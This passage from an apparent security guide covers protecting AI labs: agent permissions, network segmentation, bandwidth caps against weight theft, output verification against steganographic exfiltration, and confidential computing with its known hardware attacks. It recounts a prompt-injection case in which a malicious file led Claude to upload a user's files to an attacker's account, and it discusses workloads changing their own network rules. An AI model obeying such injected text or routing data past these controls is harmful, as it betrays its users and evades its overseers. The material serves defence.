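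The second person also has to read what they approve. If a laboratory runs 200 evaluation jobs a day on its weights, examining each one would exhaust the reviewer. Two people could instead review the job's definition once, and software could then check that every job matches it. Exports are rare enough that each one can require its own approval.

### AI agents that act for a person

An AI agent that writes code or launches jobs for a researcher is easiest to run under the researcher's own account, which NIST describes as a common model. The agent then has all the researcher's permissions, and the logs attribute its actions to the researcher. Giving the agent a separate account with broad permissions makes the logs clearer, but a junior employee could then ask it for a file they aren't allowed to open.

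Delegation avoids both problems. The agent has its own identity, and each request carries the agent's name and the person's. The policy engine allows only what appears in all of these sets:

allowed = (the person's permissions) ∩ (the limit for this kind of agent) ∩ (the grant for this task)

Suppose a researcher can read 40 datasets, this kind of agent may read 25 of those, and the task needs two of the 25. The agent gets access to only those two, and any helper agent it starts can get access to those two or fewer. Some of the standards for this already exist. OAuth 2.0 lets a person grant a program limited access, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests describes the permitted action in more detail. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the limits along a chain of agents so that permissions shrink at each step.

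The difficult part is deciding what access a task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. If the grant is too narrow, the agent keeps asking for more, and NIST warns that people who get constant requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. One remedy is a "flight plan", a list of intended actions that the user approves all at once. Booth and colleagues also ask what should happen when an agent combines several sources the user is allowed to read and the result is more sensitive than any of them. A reader commenting on NIST's post objects more broadly that every authorisation can be valid while the agent departs from what the person intended. This seems right, and permissions can't fully solve the problem, though they limit the damage the agent can do.

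NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper in February 2026 and plans to build example systems and write a practical guide. The project covers agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on the next steps. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), summarises the comments but still lists the project's status as soliciting comments.

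Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies answering a separate NIST request about agent security broadly supported unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. They considered NIST's existing identity guidelines a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Some respondents, such as Okta, sell identity products, so they have a commercial interest in giving every agent an identity.

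### A fine-tuning job that must read protected weights

Suppose a researcher at the hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 GPUs wants to fine-tune its best model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The job will run on 16 servers for six hours and must read all 800 gigabytes of weights. The researcher is one of the 12 people with access to the weights, because anyone who can run their own code on the weights could make that code copy them. The laboratory has chosen these checks and lifetimes:

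| Check | What it looks at | What it grants | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Hardware key, current employment | Login session | 12 hours |
| Device | Laptop's owner, disk encryption, updates | Continued use of the session | 1 hour, then a new check |
| Role | Project membership and end date | Certificate for the login node | 12 hours |
| Job request | Code fingerprint, dataset, model version, output folder | Place in the approval queue | 1 day |
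| Second person | The same details and the stated reason | Approval to run this exact job once | 4 hours to start it |
| Job start | Server's identity and state, job number | Workload identity | 1 hour, renewed while the job runs |
| Weight store | Workload identity, approval, model version | Permission to read one model | 15 minutes |
| Checkpoint store | Workload identity, output folder | Permission to write to one folder | 1 hour, renewed while the job runs |

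The researcher logs in at 9:00 and submits the job at 10:00. A colleague approves it at 10:20, and it starts at 11:00. Reading 800 gigabytes in 15 minutes takes about 0.9 gigabytes a second, which a training cluster's storage should manage easily. From 11:15 the job can no longer read the stored weights, but it keeps a copy in GPU memory until it ends at 17:00.

If the researcher edits the code after 10:20, its fingerprint changes and the scheduler will not start the job. The fingerprint is useful to the approver only if somebody has reviewed the code it identifies. If a server fails at 14:00, the job has to reload its files, but its permission to read them has expired. The laboratory could let the same job request another 15 minutes of access at any time before 17:00. This adds little risk because the job has already had the weights in memory.

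If the laboratory dismisses the researcher at noon, disabling the account blocks new logins. But the certificate for the login node remains valid until 21:00, and the job keeps running until 17:00. Someone also has to revoke the certificate, close any open sessions and decide whether to stop the job.

### Signs of failure

Access controls often fail because organizations leave unused access in place. An administrator account may keep full rights after its owner changes teams, and nobody would then notice a thief using it. Staff can find such dormant accounts by searching for administrators who have not logged in for perhaps 90 days. That search will miss an account that an intruder has created and uses daily. To find one, staff have to compare the current list of administrators with the record of approved ones and investigate every unexplained name.

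Tokens that outlive their jobs are easier to find, because staff can compare each token's expiry with the scheduler's record of when the job ended. A year-long token issued to a six-hour job stays usable for 8,754 hours after the job ends. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes several of these faults in one internal service: workloads shared a credential, some tokens lasted a year, and two unauthorised administrator accounts existed for nine days before responders opened a security incident.

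The approval log can also show that the second person isn't reviewing requests. If they accept nearly every request within five seconds, the laboratory doesn't have two-person authorisation in practice.

The only dormant account administrators should keep is an emergency account that works when the login service is down. Its hardware key should be in a safe, and an alarm should go off whenever anyone uses the account. If people use it every week, it has become another standing privilege.

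## Dividing the cluster and limiting outbound traffic

A leftover token is dangerous only if whoever holds it can reach a service that accepts it. Segmentation divides a network into parts with a policy check between them, which removes most routes to those services. Limits on egress, the traffic leaving a machine, segment or site, restrict where an intruder or misbehaving job can send data it has obtained, and how quickly.

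### The four zones

The NIST guide *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, applies the same zones to AI sites.

| Zone | What it contains | Who connects to it | A typical danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, file-transfer nodes, the gateway for customers' requests | Users and customers | Stolen logins and attacks on internet-facing software |
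| Management | Scheduler, name server, logs, remote power controls | Administrators, after extra checks | An intruder can control the other zones from here |
| Computing | GPU nodes and the fast network between them | Jobs that the scheduler has placed | One job reads what another left in memory |
| Storage | Training data, checkpoints, model files | Compute nodes and file-transfer nodes | A rogue machine that attaches a file system controls all its data |

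Only the access zone connects to the outside world. Guo and colleagues strongly recommend separate physical networks for management, fast GPU traffic and ordinary user traffic, each connected only to the machines that need it. In May 2026, NIST (2026) followed the guide with an overlay that adapts 60 of its general security controls to supercomputers.

Four zones are too few for most AI sites. The hypothetical laboratory with 250 servers would put training, customer queries and agents' code in separate segments, and the agents' segment would have no network route to the stored model weights.

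Most supercomputer file systems rely on each connected machine's operating system to enforce file permissions, so a job that takes full control of one compute node may be able to read every project's files. Object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as the backbone of AI data centres, suits zero trust better. It supports only two basic operations, storing and fetching objects, and an enforcement point can check each operation against the job's workload identity.

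### Why the GPU network can't check every request

GPUs in a training run exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA). Once two servers have set up a connection, the network card in one reads or writes the other's memory without involving the operating system in each transfer. This is fast, but Guo and colleagues point out that it can bypass the operating system kernel's protections. A firewall running in the kernel does not handle this traffic.

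Checking each transfer with a policy engine would take too long. In one common method, *n* GPUs combine their results by passing data around a ring, which takes 2(*n* − 1) hops in sequence. The laboratory's training servers hold 1,600 GPUs, so one exchange takes 3,198 hops. If approval added a millisecond to each hop, the exchange would take 3.2 seconds longer, and a ten-second training step with 50 exchanges would take 160 seconds longer. A tree-shaped route needs only about 22 hops per exchange, which cuts the delay to 1.1 seconds per step, but that is still an 11 per cent slowdown. The policy engine would also have to process some 14,000 requests a second for a single job.

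The usual compromise is to treat all of a job's servers as one unit:

1. The scheduler chooses the servers and sends the list to the network's controller.
2. The controller puts those servers in a partition of their own, and the switches drop traffic between partitions.
3. GPUs inside the partition exchange data without further checks.
4. Any request that leaves the partition, for example to storage, passes through an enforcement point that checks the workload identity.
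5. When the job ends, the site resets the GPUs, reboots the servers and checks their firmware before another job can use them.

The enforcement point can run on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. A job that takes over a server can rewrite a firewall in that server's operating system, but not the rules on the DPU, as long as the DPU accepts changes only from the management network and has no flaw the job can exploit from the server.

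The partition is still an implicit trust zone. If a job runs on 50 servers and an intruder takes over one of them, the other 49 are probably exposed, along with any weights in their memory, but the cluster's remaining 200 servers are not. A site should therefore not save effort by putting two jobs in one partition, especially if one runs unreviewed code.

Guo and colleagues give no measured overheads for these checks. They advise each site to benchmark its security tools and decide whether the slowdown is acceptable. They also note that file-transfer nodes often run without an ordinary firewall because it would slow them down. At an AI site, such a node is an obvious route for stealing weights, so it needs some other limit on outbound traffic.

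Thiergart and colleagues also require encryption on the links between GPUs. This protects against someone tapping a cable, but a compromised server working on the job still receives the data in usable form. For traffic between buildings on the larger SL5 network, they require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They say it is an open question whether even several such devices would stop a state attacker on a long-distance link.

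### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Under default-deny egress, the network blocks every outbound connection unless a rule allows it. Each rule should specify the kind of workload, the destination, the protocol, an owner and an expiry date. For example, a rule could let evaluation jobs write to the results store until 31 March. A rule that lets the cluster use the web is too broad, because it covers every job and nearly every destination.

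Many sites stop there and describe their jobs as having no direct internet access. That may be true, but a job may still be able to get data out through a shared service that it can contact and that can contact the internet. Such a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service is called a transitive path.

In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the AI model Claude works on a user's files inside a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet domains, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's file-storage service (InfoQ, 2026). The network check allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that virtual machine and blocks request headers that tell a server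 to fetch something itself. Uploading to an attacker's account requires a different token, so the upload fails.

The rule allowed a whole domain, when only one account and a few operations were safe to allow. An enforcement point must inspect the request to tell the difference, so a firewall that filters only by address isn't enough for services that many customers share.

### Mapping transitive paths

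A site can look for these paths before an attacker or a model does. It draws a map in which each workload, service and outside network is a point, with an arrow from A to B wherever A can send data to B or make B act. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. List every destination that each kind of workload may contact.
2. For each of those services, list what it can contact and which of its actions a caller can influence.
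3. Repeat for the services behind them until no new ones appear.
4. Search the map for any route from the workload to the internet.
5. Break each route, then try to use it from inside a real job.

A computer should do the searching. If a job can contact five services, each of those can contact four others, and each of these can contact four more, there are already 80 three-hop routes. Suppose the laboratory's agent servers may contact five services, none of which is on the internet:

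| Permitted service | How a request could get outside | How to break the path |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | It downloads missing packages on request | Let only staff start downloads |
| Name server | It forwards unknown names to outside servers | Answer internal names only |
| Code repository | New code starts a build server that has web access | Deny the build server egress too |
| Model service | It opens web addresses that appear in a prompt | Turn off fetching for this segment |
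| Log collector | It copies error messages to an outside chat service | Send a fixed alert without the job's text |

Looking up an address can send data out of the cluster, because the name in the lookup can carry a short message to whoever runs the outside server. People rarely think of lookups this way, so the name server is easy to overlook.

Data may leave the cluster hours after a job writes it. For example, a job may write a file to a shared folder at noon, and a backup program with internet access may copy that folder to a cloud service at midnight. The job never connects to the cloud service, so a map of outbound paths based only on firewall rules would miss this route. The map should also include shared storage and every program that later reads it.

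The search can prove that no path exists on the map, but the map may be wrong, so testing from inside a job remains necessary until formal verification is practical for a whole cluster. Formal verification means mathematical proof that a system can't do certain things, such as send data out without permission. It ranked ninth among the field's most important needs in the expert survey by Gekker and colleagues.

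### Why no workload may change its own network rules

Dividing the cluster and limiting outbound traffic both fail if a job can edit the rules that enforce them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. A model with that much access may well be able to reach the network settings too, unless someone has deliberately blocked it from doing so.

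Jobs should not have an administrator's password, but a job without one may still be able to change its network rules indirectly. It might edit the file the site uses to deploy its firewall settings, or ask the scheduler to start a second job whose label gives it looser rules. Scheduler processes hold high privileges and act for users, so a flaw in one could also let a job change the rules. The map of transitive paths should therefore include a point for "can change the network rules", and no workload should have a route to it.

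The site should set the label from the approved job definition, so that neither the job nor the person launching it can set a weaker one. People sometimes choose a weaker label by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### How a bandwidth cap protects large weights

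A service that answers customers has to send something out, so default-deny can't close every exit from the inference servers. It can make the exit narrow. Model weights are very large and text is very small, and a cap on outbound bandwidth makes use of the difference. The time needed to send out a model is

time = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ outbound bits per second

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could send it out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at one gigabit a second, which is an ordinary speed for a server.

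Now suppose the service sends a total of 100,000 tokens a second to its customers. A token is a short word or a piece of one, and 16 bits are enough to distinguish 65,536 tokens. The service needs 100,000 × 16 = 1.6 million bits a second, or 1.6 Mbit/s. If the site caps outbound traffic at that rate, stealing the same weights would take about 58 days. A larger vocabulary changes this only slightly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses about 17 bits a token for a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. At 17 bits a token, the cap would rise to 1.7 Mbit/s and the theft would take about 54 days.

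To finish in those 58 days, the thief would have to take over the entire outbound channel, and customers would notice when their answers stopped. But a cap set for peak demand leaves spare capacity at quiet times. If the service uses half the cap on average, a thief could use the other half without displacing any answers and finish in about 116 days. The site should therefore also compare outbound traffic with the number of answers it has served.

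By itself, the cap only delays the loss of the weights, but combined with monitoring it gives staff time to respond. If they discover the theft after a week, the thief has at most 12 per cent of the weights, which is probably of little use.

Several things shorten the time:

- A thief can round the weights to fewer bits before sending them. At four bits each, the 58 days become 29, and the stolen model works somewhat less well.
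- A cap on each server is much weaker than a cap on the whole segment. With 30 servers that may each send 1.6 Mbit/s, the weights could be gone in less than two days.
- If the model is a modified version of a published one, the thief may need only the differences.
- An attacker can send the model many questions and train a copy on its answers, which is called distillation. Those answers are the service's normal traffic, so the cap has no special effect on them.

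The cap also does not protect small secrets. At 1.6 Mbit/s, an attacker can send out a one-megabyte document describing a training method in five seconds. A 256-bit encryption key takes almost no time to send, so the cap does not protect the weights if a thief already has an encrypted copy from a stolen backup disk.

### What the SL5 Standard and Anthropic do

The SL5 Standard requires hardware to enforce the cap on outbound traffic, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit. The standard leaves the rate to the organisation, which chooses it based on the size of its model and how long it wants to resist theft. Thiergart and colleagues also call for monitoring, and the underlying NIST control requires regular tests that try to get data out.

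A public chat service would not fit their isolated design, but internal research alone could easily send more than 1.6 Mbit/s out of the Weight Enclave. They suggest keeping systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave and sending out only what people or other systems need. For example, the enclave could withhold a model's thinking tokens, the working text it produces before an answer. If these make up three-quarters of the tokens, a 1.6 Mbit/s channel can shrink to 0.4 Mbit/s, and stealing the weights then takes about 231 days. The enclave could also send out only a plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside carry it out.

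Compression can reduce the traffic further. Rinberg and colleagues report that methods using a language model to predict the text shrink it to about a tenth of its size. A token is about four characters of English, or 32 bits as plain text, so a tenth is roughly 3.2 bits. The 1.6 Mbit/s service would then need a fifth of its bandwidth. The site has to lower the cap to match, or a thief could use the freed bandwidth. It also needs a small model outside the boundary to unpack the text, which takes computing time.

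In a stricter protocol, a small model asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits cross the boundary. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Some of the gain came from the small model reconsidering its work, because it also improved when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems that only the stronger models had solved, it did slightly better answering its own questions than asking the stronger model. The method is interesting for very strict enclaves, but few customers would accept it in place of the stronger model's full answer.

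Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing model weights. The company aims to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to finish before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network. It published no rates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's models. Anthropic also reported that to set limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped them detect and respond to attacks.

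### Checking that the outputs come from the model

A thief who stays under the cap on outbound traffic can still hide weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. A filter that searches for long strings of numbers won't find them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced each answer.

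A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server then picks one with the help of random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. If the server runs the same model on the same text with the same seed, it nearly always picks the same token. Small rounding differences between runs leave the choice open for only about 2 per cent of tokens. The check uses this regularity:

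1. The server that passes answers to customers records each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of the records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each position, it works out which tokens an honest server could have picked.
4. It reports answers that contain implausible tokens to the security team.

A thief who wants to avoid detection can then hide information only in the choice among plausible tokens. With *k* plausible tokens to choose from, the thief can hide at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

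Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. They estimate that a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days to steal instead of about one day. With the same slowdown, theft from the capped service above would take about 32 years instead of 58 days, if the result holds for a model more than 30 times larger.

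Checking the answers takes less computation than producing them did. The checking server already has the full text, so it can process every token in one pass, at three to ten times as many tokens a second as writing them one by one. If the prompts are short, rechecking 1 per cent of traffic at five times the speed would add about 0.2 per cent to the computing bill.

False alarms may be the larger problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below one in 100 in one passage and as one in 10,000 in another. If the rate applies to each token, rechecking 1,000 tokens a second would produce either up to ten false alarms a second or one every ten seconds. Staff can't investigate that many alarms by hand in either case, so they need a rule for combining scores by user, server or day. The researchers leave that rule to each site because the best choice depends on how the thief spreads the data.

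The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The log and the checking server must be trustworthy, the thief must not be able to predict which answers will be sampled, and there must be no other channel for leaking data, such as the timing of replies. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which is one more copy to guard. The method detects tampering with the server, so it would miss a model trained to put secrets into its normal answers.

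### Services that send images or video

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap on outbound traffic depends on the model weights being much larger than the necessary outputs. Text is small enough to meet this condition, but they require other controls where it isn't met.

A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, as much data as 500,000 tokens. A service that sends 20 such images a second needs 160 Mbit/s, and at that rate a thief could send out the trillion weights in about 14 hours. Streaming generated video to 200 customers at 5 Mbit/s each brings the required bandwidth back to one gigabit a second, enough to steal the weights in 2.2 hours. Data is also easier to hide in images than in text, because a thief can change the last bit of many pixels without visibly altering the picture. The tests by Rinberg and colleagues covered only text.

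A company can reduce the problem by separating the models. The large text model stays behind the narrow cap and sends a written description of a few hundred tokens to an image generator in another segment with the wide connection. Stealing the text model would still take 58 days. The bandwidth limit gives the generator almost no protection, because a thief could copy its 20 billion weights, at two bytes each, in about half an hour at 160 Mbit/s. The company has to protect the generator by other means or accept that it may be stolen. If a single large model produces both text and video, the company can't make this split and has to choose between a slower service and a cap too loose to delay a thief by more than a few hours.

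## Protecting weights and data while they are in use

A cap on outbound traffic slows a thief who copies weights over the network, but it does not stop someone who controls the server, such as an administrator at a rented data centre, from reading the weights in its memory.

Encrypting stored files makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key, but it doesn't stop an intruder on a running server that has already unlocked the files. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines, but not from an intruder at either end. Both leave the weights readable in memory while the model runs.

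Encryption in use, usually called confidential computing, protects weights and data while they are being processed. The processor keeps data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Attackers can still target the chip, the traffic between chip and memory, and the program that handles the decrypted data.

### Trusted execution environments on processors and GPUs

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted and hidden from the machine's operator. Intel's SGX does this for a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do it for a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. On an ordinary server, the software that runs the virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can read all their memory. With TDX or SEV-SNP, it can read only encrypted data, although it can still shut a virtual machine down.

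The user has to trust the chip maker instead. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the user must trust that AMD has built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe, and has left no exploitable flaw in the firmware of its security processor.

A processor's protection covers only its own memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that the weights become exposed once computation moves to the GPU. NVIDIA therefore built a confidential mode into its H100 and Blackwell GPUs. This mode blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts the link between processor and GPU. On Blackwell servers, it also encrypts traffic among the GPUs.

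The GPU can't provide this protection alone. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the confidential VM has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who compromises the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. Thiergart and colleagues want future chips to block host access on their own, regardless of what happens on the processor.

### Releasing weights to a data centre the owner doesn't control

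Suppose the hypothetical laboratory rents ten eight-GPU servers abroad to answer customers there. It controls neither the building nor the administrators, and it doesn't want them to have its 800 gigabytes of weights. Attestation, signed evidence from hardware of which software a machine is running, lets it check each server before sending the key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for this situation, which the laboratory could apply as follows:

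1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted files to the data centre. The key stays on the laboratory's own premises in a key broker, a server that releases keys only under set conditions.
2. The data centre starts a confidential VM. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads, a number that changes if even one byte of the software changes. This number is the measurement.
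3. The VM asks each GPU for a signed report on its firmware and on whether confidential mode is on.
4. The VM contacts the key broker, which replies with a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version and the random number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. A verification service checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates. It then compares the measurement and the versions with the laboratory's approved list.
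6. If everything matches, the broker sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the VM.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPUs over the encrypted link.

If an administrator adds a debugging tool to the software, the measurement changes and the broker does not release the key. The administrator still has the encrypted files but can't decrypt them.

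The laboratory has to keep the approved list up to date. In August 2026, Intel released firmware updates for high-severity flaws in TDX (Intel, 2026). A server with the old firmware still produces a genuine report, so the broker will keep giving it the key until somebody removes that version from the list. If the laboratory removes it before the data centre has updated its servers, any server that restarts with the old firmware can't get the key and stops serving customers. VMs that are already running keep the key even after the list changes. The laboratory should therefore agree on a deadline for the update with the data centre, then change the list and restart every VM.

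Attestation also can't show that approved software is secure. If the serving program has a bug that lets a customer read its files, its measurement will still match the approved value, and the customer can still read the weights.

### Published designs for confidential inference

NVIDIA's design is for companies that want to run another company's model on their own machines. It puts each program in a small confidential VM and manages the VMs with Kubernetes, a common tool for running software on clusters, so existing applications need no rewriting. The design protects customers' questions the same way it protects the weights. It doesn't protect against bugs in the application or an operator who stops the work, and connections between applications need their own encryption.

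Meta's Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp, must instead protect users' messages from the company that runs the model, so the client has to verify the server before sending anything. That check can fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw also affects Edgeless Systems' product Contrast.

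Cloud providers rent out the hardware for such designs. Google announced confidential H100 machines for Kubernetes clusters in May 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested another Google Cloud offering, a confidential VM with a single H100. That GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory's model would need at least ten of them. A single-GPU service can protect a small model or a customer's data, but it can't hold the laboratory's model.

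### What confidential mode costs

Wang and colleagues work at Mozilla and make neither the chips nor the cloud service, so their figures are a good place to start. They ran two open models with confidential mode on and off. Secure Boot, which checks a machine's start-up software, was off, so they didn't test a fully secured server.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers newer B200 GPUs and a wider range of workloads. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report the bad results. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines a server that repeatedly swaps models in and out of one GPU.

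| Hardware and model | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, several models | Swapping models in and out | 31 to 41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| One B200, Qwen3-8B | Standard serving software | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
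| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Modified serving software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Answers of 256 tokens | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, a 41-billion-weight model | Training | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |

All the losses here are relative to normal mode. Wang and colleagues divide by the confidential-mode figure instead, which gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for the same measurements.

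The losses vary so much because the delay comes from communication, while the GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common serving program sends about 185 instructions per step, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. Standard software may also make the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the processor, but a modified version removes that wait.

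The overhead of encrypting data between GPUs is harder to avoid, because encryption takes 10 to 18 per cent of their bandwidth. The GPUs exchange most data while processing the prompt, so a long answer spreads the overhead over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the loss from encryption to 1.5 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the throughput.

For the laboratory's 30 inference servers, a 3 per cent loss means buying one more server to serve the same customers, and a 17.5 per cent loss means buying seven. An engineer who spends a month on the serving software could therefore save the price of several servers.

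Loading is also slower in confidential mode. If eight GPUs share the 800 gigabytes, each must receive 100. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. At those speeds, loading takes between 10 and 29 seconds instead of two. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads its model once a day, but it matters a great deal if the server switches models every few minutes.

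Confidential mode's main drawback is that it slows training across many servers. It blocks direct RDMA transfers between GPUs on different servers, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the slowdown, and they expect a new device standard to eventually make this extra step unnecessary. Until then, the laboratory could reasonably use confidential mode for inference and leave it off for its 200 training servers.

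### Attacks that need access to the machine

Early versions of SGX protected a small amount of memory thoroughly. To cover the terabyte or so in a large server, chip makers gave up some of that protection. The same data at the same address now always produces the same encrypted text under the same key. The processor also can't check whether the data in memory is the latest version.

Researchers have exploited both weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Two attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used devices costing $50 to $1,000 on DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, reports that the attacks defeated both confidentiality and attestation.

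Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did the same to DDR5, the current generation of memory, for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and control of the server's software. They extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports. With this key they could sign reports for unprotected machines, and they ran GPU workloads without protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

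This is a serious problem for the laboratory in the example above, because an attacker doesn't need to enter the data centre. They could buy a server, extract its key, and send the key broker a report forged with that key. The broker would then send them the decryption key, and they could read the weights if they had a copy of the encrypted files.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026), published in September 2026, describes an attack that uses a device built from $159 of parts. The attacker needs brief physical access once to install the device, and control of the host software from then on. The device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. Earlier DDR5 attacks could only observe memory traffic, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On Intel TDX, the researchers read a protected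 VM's memory and made a VM with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode would not have prevented the forged attestation.

In response to the 2025 attacks, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had already declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though Intel (2025) recommended the stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel can't repair the memory encryption on existing processors with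 an update.

The companies' position is consistent with their technical documents, which had always excluded physical attacks. But a customer who buys confidential computing for protection against a data-centre operator is guarding against someone with physical access to the machines.

### Attacks through software alone

Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of an AMD confidential VM, or forge its attestation report. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovers data that such a VM has left in the processor's cache, and AMD has assigned the flaw a vulnerability number. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reported in February that Intel's work with Google had found a TDX flaw that could lead to full compromise.

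Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, and attestation then shows the owner which servers have it. This check fails if an attacker can falsify the reported version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. With that secret, an attacker can report firmware that the machine isn't running. The laboratory should leave those processors off its approved list.

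### Proving who runs the machine

Because the chip makers won't address physical attacks soon, some model owners will want to know where a server is as well as what it runs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that data centre operators sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The model owner compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report, which takes about five milliseconds. A key that an attacker extracts from their own server fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier. AMD has a similar scheme for registered cloud providers, and Intel has one for its own processors.

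The laboratory rents only ten servers, so it could put their identifiers on its approved list. That would stop the attacker with a server at home, but not a technician at the data centre. Sakurai explicitly does not cover attackers with physical access to the certified machines, so the laboratory still has to rely on the operator's locks, cameras and staff vetting.

### Which adversaries it stops

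On patched hardware, confidential computing defends well against remote administrators, other customers on the same server, and intruders who have taken over the hypervisor, but poorly against anyone who can open the server and has some skill with electronics. RAND requires encryption of weights in use from SL4 upwards, where the attackers are state hacking groups, which can afford a $159 device. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among the field's most important needs, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The module would address the physical attacks that current products exclude.

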